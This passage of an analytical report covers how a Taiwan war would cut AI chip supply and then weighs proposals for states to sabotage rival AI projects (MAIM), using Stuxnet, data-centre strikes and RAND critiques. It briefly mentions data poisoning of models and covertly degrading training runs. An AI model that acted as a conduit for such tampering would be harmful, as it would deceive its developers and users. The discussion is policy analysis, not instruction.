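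The growth rate has little effect on the first result. Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of about 3.3 times a year, close to a doubling every seven months. At that rate, the two-year cut would still set the stock back by about 22 months, and losing a fifth of the stock would set it back by 2.3 months. The length of the interruption matters most and is also the hardest number to predict.

### What the calculation leaves out

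The formula does not account for chips that fail or are retired. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its estimates, which makes little difference while the stock is growing fast but would matter more if supply collapsed. If a tenth of the chips failed or were retired each year, two years of supply at a tenth of the old level would only just replace the losses, and the delay would be about 24 months instead of 22.

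It also assumes that the stock returns to its old growth rate as soon as the interruption ends. Factories would restart in stages, so the delay would keep growing until output recovered. Chips take months to package, ship and install, so both the shortage and the recovery would come later.

Shortages of electricity or money could have slowed the growth of AI computing even without a war, and the war would then have reduced supply by fewer chips. The delay would not be much shorter, however. Even if growth had been very slow, two years at a tenth of normal supply would have meant losing 21.6 months of normal supply.

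A world total also doesn't show who loses. A company with chips already installed could keep working, while one waiting for its first large delivery might fail. Countries with few AI chips would probably find it even harder to buy or rent them.

### Who would get the remaining chips

The leading AI developers could gain compute by outbidding other users, even if the world total stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers and to systems that choose advertisements and videos. If the leading developers used half and took over the rest, their compute would double, equal to about nine months of normal growth. They could not take all of it, but taking part would make up for some of the lost supply.

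The developers could also move chips from serving users to training new models. But some older chips are poorly suited to large training runs, and the developers would lose the income that pays for the research. They might raise prices and limit free use before turning away paying customers.

Governments might allocate scarce AI chips themselves. During the Second World War, the United States stopped almost all production of civilian cars for more than three years. In 1950 it passed the Defense Production Act, which let the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones. In a war over Taiwan, the armed forces would want compute for analysing intelligence, planning operations and defending networks. Those tasks mostly involve running existing models, so giving them priority could slow the training of new ones. But a government that thought a better model would win the war might take chips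 from everyone else and give them to one developer.

### Why progress might slow less than computing

Progress in AI also comes from better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same chips. A 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

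If algorithms kept improving at their prewar rate through a two-year war that cut chip supply to a tenth, better algorithms and the few new chips would together provide about 14 months' worth of normal progress. AI would fall about 10 months behind, compared with 22 months if algorithms didn't improve. If they improved only half as fast, the setback would be about 17 months.

The slower case may be more realistic. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, and some of the largest measured improvements, such as the transformer design used in today's language models, give their full benefit only in large training runs. But scarcity would also give researchers a reason to work on efficiency. American export controls have given Chinese developers that reason for years, and DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 Nvidia chips.

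Epoch AI notes that in a slowdown without a war, companies can still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute, and it expects chips to keep improving. In a war over Taiwan, better chips might still exist as designs, but few factories could make them.

### Whether China would gain

China would probably gain compute relative to the United States, though less than its proximity to Taiwan might suggest. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and China had 15%. Most American computing capacity would survive a war in Asia, but it would no longer grow quickly. China makes some of its own AI chips and could continue if its factories were not damaged.

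China's domestic production of AI chips started from a low level. In the third quarter of 2024, Huawei's chips added about 45,000 H100 equivalents to the world's stock, compared with about 790,000 from Nvidia's H100 and H200, according to Epoch AI. Huawei has expanded production since, but it obtained many of its early AI dies from TSMC through an intermediary. A war would end such purchases and make smuggling much harder. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024–25.

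If the United States began with five times China's compute, and over two years its stock grew by 19% while China doubled its own from domestic production, the American advantage would fall to about three times. The assumption that China doubles its stock is generous, because its chipmakers depend on foreign machines and materials that sanctions would cut off, and its armed forces would compete for their output. If China's stock also grew by only 19%, the American advantage would stay at five times.

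If the compute ratio narrowed, the American lead would shrink by a smaller proportion. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would be worth a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, a fall in the advantage from fivefold to threefold would shorten the lead by only about two and a half months.

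The institute also estimated that China recovered about half of the 13 months through distillation, which means training its models on the output of American ones. China calls accusations of distillation unfounded. If that estimate is right and American companies managed to block Chinese users during a war, China could lose more from the end of distillation than it gained from the chip shortage.

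## Proposals to sabotage a rival's AI projects

Some strategists want governments to be ready to sabotage a rival's AI project before it gives that rival a decisive advantage. They argue that no great power would try to race ahead if it knew its rivals could do this.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known version of this idea is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower would have answered a nuclear attack by the other with devastating retaliation.

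Their argument goes like this:

1. A state gets close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Its rivals fear that it could then develop overwhelming new weapons, perhaps even ones that defeat their nuclear forces.
2. The rivals cannot rely on its promises of restraint. If it kept control of the AI, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger.
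3. The rivals can disrupt the project. They might begin by covertly degrading its training runs, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.
4. The leading state foresees this, so it gives up the attempt or negotiates limits that apply to both sides.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. They argue that this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

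MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate for an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

At least four conditions have to hold for the threat to work:

- States can see how far their rivals have got, and can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.
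- The projects remain vulnerable, so that an attack would cause a long delay.
- The leading state believes that its rivals would really attack.
- Both sides can keep a limited attack from growing into a war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that, under such proposals, AI projects would need enough security to stop terrorists or criminals from stealing a model, but not so much that other states could no longer watch and sabotage them. It is doubtful that such a level exists, because a weakness that lets in one foreign intelligence service may also let in others, or a criminal gang.

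### Stuxnet

The best-documented sabotage of a rival's strategic technology is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. It made them spin at harmful speeds while operators saw normal readings. The plant was not connected to the internet, and Dutch intelligence reportedly recruited an engineer who helped get the software inside. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

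In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The number is uncertain because Iran's centrifuges often broke down anyway.

Estimates of the delay differ more. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years. Those officials had a reason to view their own operation favourably. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka concluded in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that Stuxnet had not set the programme back, though it might have slowed its expansion for a time. She noted that Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing. That doesn't rule out a delay, since nobody knows how fast capacity would have grown without the attack.

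Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013, roughly twice as many as before the attack. A negotiated agreement in 2015 then reduced the number enriching uranium to about 5,000, a far larger cut than sabotage had ever achieved. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz again. Iran blamed Israel and within a week began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

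This history gives some support to MAIM. Stuxnet did not start a war in 2010, although many analysts see later Iranian cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco as retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope only to delay dangerous AI projects for some years, until states can verify one another's behaviour. By the official estimate, Stuxnet did delay Iran's nuclear programme, though for less time than that.

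Stuxnet bought time but did not deter Iran. The attackers wanted the breakdowns to look like ordinary faults, and a state that does not know it is under attack has no reason to change course. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing a project is itself a deterrent. The victim would still have to realise that the failure was deliberate, which would be hard with a large training run because hardware faults are frequent.

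Iran was also a weaker opponent than China or the United States would be. It had a few enrichment plants and no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Data centres as strategic targets

The data-centre strikes of 2026 showed that AI sites are vulnerable even to fairly cheap drones. The strikes are weaker evidence about deterrence, because the attackers were already at war with the countries they hit, or with those countries' allies, and none was trying to prevent superintelligence.

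The victims' responses to past attacks and threats do not support MAIM. Ukraine responded to Russia's attacks on its data centres by attacking Russian ones. After Iran threatened Stargate UAE, the Emirates considered splitting it up and partly burying it, but did not abandon it. A rival that disperses and hardens its computing in response to a threat is less vulnerable to the next one.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) use the Gulf strikes to argue that data centres become strategic targets once AI is an instrument of national power. They compare AI sites to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. They work at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory. Their June 2026 study maps the chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers a country needs for AI. Each country in the model tries to increase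 its own supply of these and may try to reduce its rival's.

In Clancy and Naugle's model, an attacker could limit a country's electricity supply instead of attacking its chips, because a country with too little electricity cannot use all its chips. They suggest that a foreign state might do this without damaging anything, by stirring up existing local opposition to data centres and the power projects that supply them.

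The study includes no numerical simulation, so it cannot show which attack would cause the longest delay or whether any would deter a rival. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* concludes that an adversary would mostly begin with cyber methods. That conclusion is plausible, but the study itself does not rank the methods.

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves wrongly. Clancy and Naugle leave it for later work. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might tamper with an American model or merely claim that it had. Either could make the United States afraid to use its own AI for military work. A false claim would take almost no effort, though developers would presumably learn to ignore such claims if nothing ever went wrong.

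### Whether rivals can see the danger coming

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would make two kinds of mistake. They might take a harmless project for a dangerous one, or they might miss a real breakthrough. For example, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service and the United States might think China was racing to superintelligence. Breakthroughs could be missed because satellites can be used to count data centres but not to detect a better algorithm. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing than they expected.

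Arnold thinks these uncertainties could push both sides towards attacking early. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is may decide that waiting is riskier than attacking, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike first. More intensive spying might not reduce the tension, because the access that lets a state monitor a project also lets it steal from it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that inspections of data centres could eventually supplement spying.

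The uncertainty would exist anyway, but a mistaken estimate is more dangerous when both governments have plans to attack based on it. A few months may also be too little time to prepare an attack. American planners reportedly began work on Stuxnet in 2006, about three years before it did its known damage. States could prepare in advance, but only against systems they already understood.

### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

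In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would stop a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres, spread training across sites or move some of it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take money and effort away from research. So even a threat that failed to stop a project might slow it.

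The figures support the critics. The five largest AI sites together hold only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. By the delay formula used for Taiwan, destroying half of all AI chips would set computing back by about nine months at first, but the delay would shrink to less than three months after a year if new chips kept arriving as planned. An attacker could prolong the delay by also destroying chip factories, but that would mean attacking Taiwan, a third country.

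The state under attack could also give all its surviving AI chips to its leading developer. Suppose that developer had a tenth of the country's chips before a strike destroyed half of them. With all the remaining chips, it would have five times as many as before. The attack would have hurt the rest of the economy and sped up the project it was meant to stop.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, states could threaten one another only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation.

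### Where the threshold lies

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious threshold because everyone would recognise a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI has no such threshold, since a country could add computing power and automate research a little at a time without any single step seeming worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as a threshold, but argue that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack on infrastructure might bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

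Volt Typhoon makes that example seem less reassuring. The vague threat may have discouraged hackers from cutting off the power, but it did not stop them from getting into utilities' networks and staying there. And China has had little reason to cause a blackout in peacetime, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the threat works. Recursion is also likely to arrive gradually, as people hand over more of the research to AI, and an ambiguous threshold may deter gradual progress poorly even if it deters a sudden leap well.

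### Whether the threat would deter or start a war

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made some of the most serious objections, which Mazarr summarises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubted that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also thought that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and that mutual suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

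They also argued that the threat gives a state little reason to stop, since stopping costs it the project and so does being sabotaged. A simple calculation shows the problem. Let V be the value a state places on winning the race, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and D the harm an attack does beyond the loss of the project. If stopping is worth nothing, the threat deters only when

**pD > (1 − p)V**

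If sabotage had an 80% chance of success, D would have to be more than a quarter of V. A state that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would put V very high. Covert sabotage like Stuxnet does little extra harm, so it would rarely deter such a state, while an attack that did enough harm might start the war. If a state could get its rival to stop too, it would value stopping more, and a weaker threat might then work. The best version of MAIM therefore enforces an agreement.

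Hendrycks and Khoja accept that deterrence might fail, but think the threats would still be useful. They want states to announce a series of escalating responses, starting with minor disruption, so that each response serves as a warning before the next. A rival that continued despite the warnings would reveal its intentions. They also reject the charge that MAIM is aggressive, because they regard a bid for total dominance as the original aggression.

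The ladder would work only if both sides agreed on which steps were minor. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might intend an attack on an AI site as a warning, but the United States might see it as an attack on its economy and armed forces, which would use the same computing.

Delaney estimates the probability of the whole argument, with China as the threatened state. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. By his definitions, the six-month delay needs only the first two, which gives 42%. That 42% includes a 17% chance that China attacks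 and the United States does not back down, the outcome the critics fear most. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and the attacks he considers range from hacking to nuclear strikes.

### Resilience as an alternative

Two RAND publications from 2026 instead recommend making AI harder to sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends that the United States watch Chinese progress closely, keep up with it, and disperse, conceal and harden its own AI infrastructure. He argues that peace held in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM does the opposite by keeping both sides ready to strike.

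*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. It also proposes developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It does not propose trying to win the AI race or slow it.

Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as he expects, so that no country suddenly gains total dominance. A state that fell slightly behind could then safely wait. But if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about recursion, waiting would be dangerous, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

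Some resilience measures could also alarm a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a country's refusal to be open about hidden and heavily fortified AI sites as evidence that it was making a bid for dominance. Spare transformers and backup sites should worry nobody, because they help a country recover from accidents as well as attacks.
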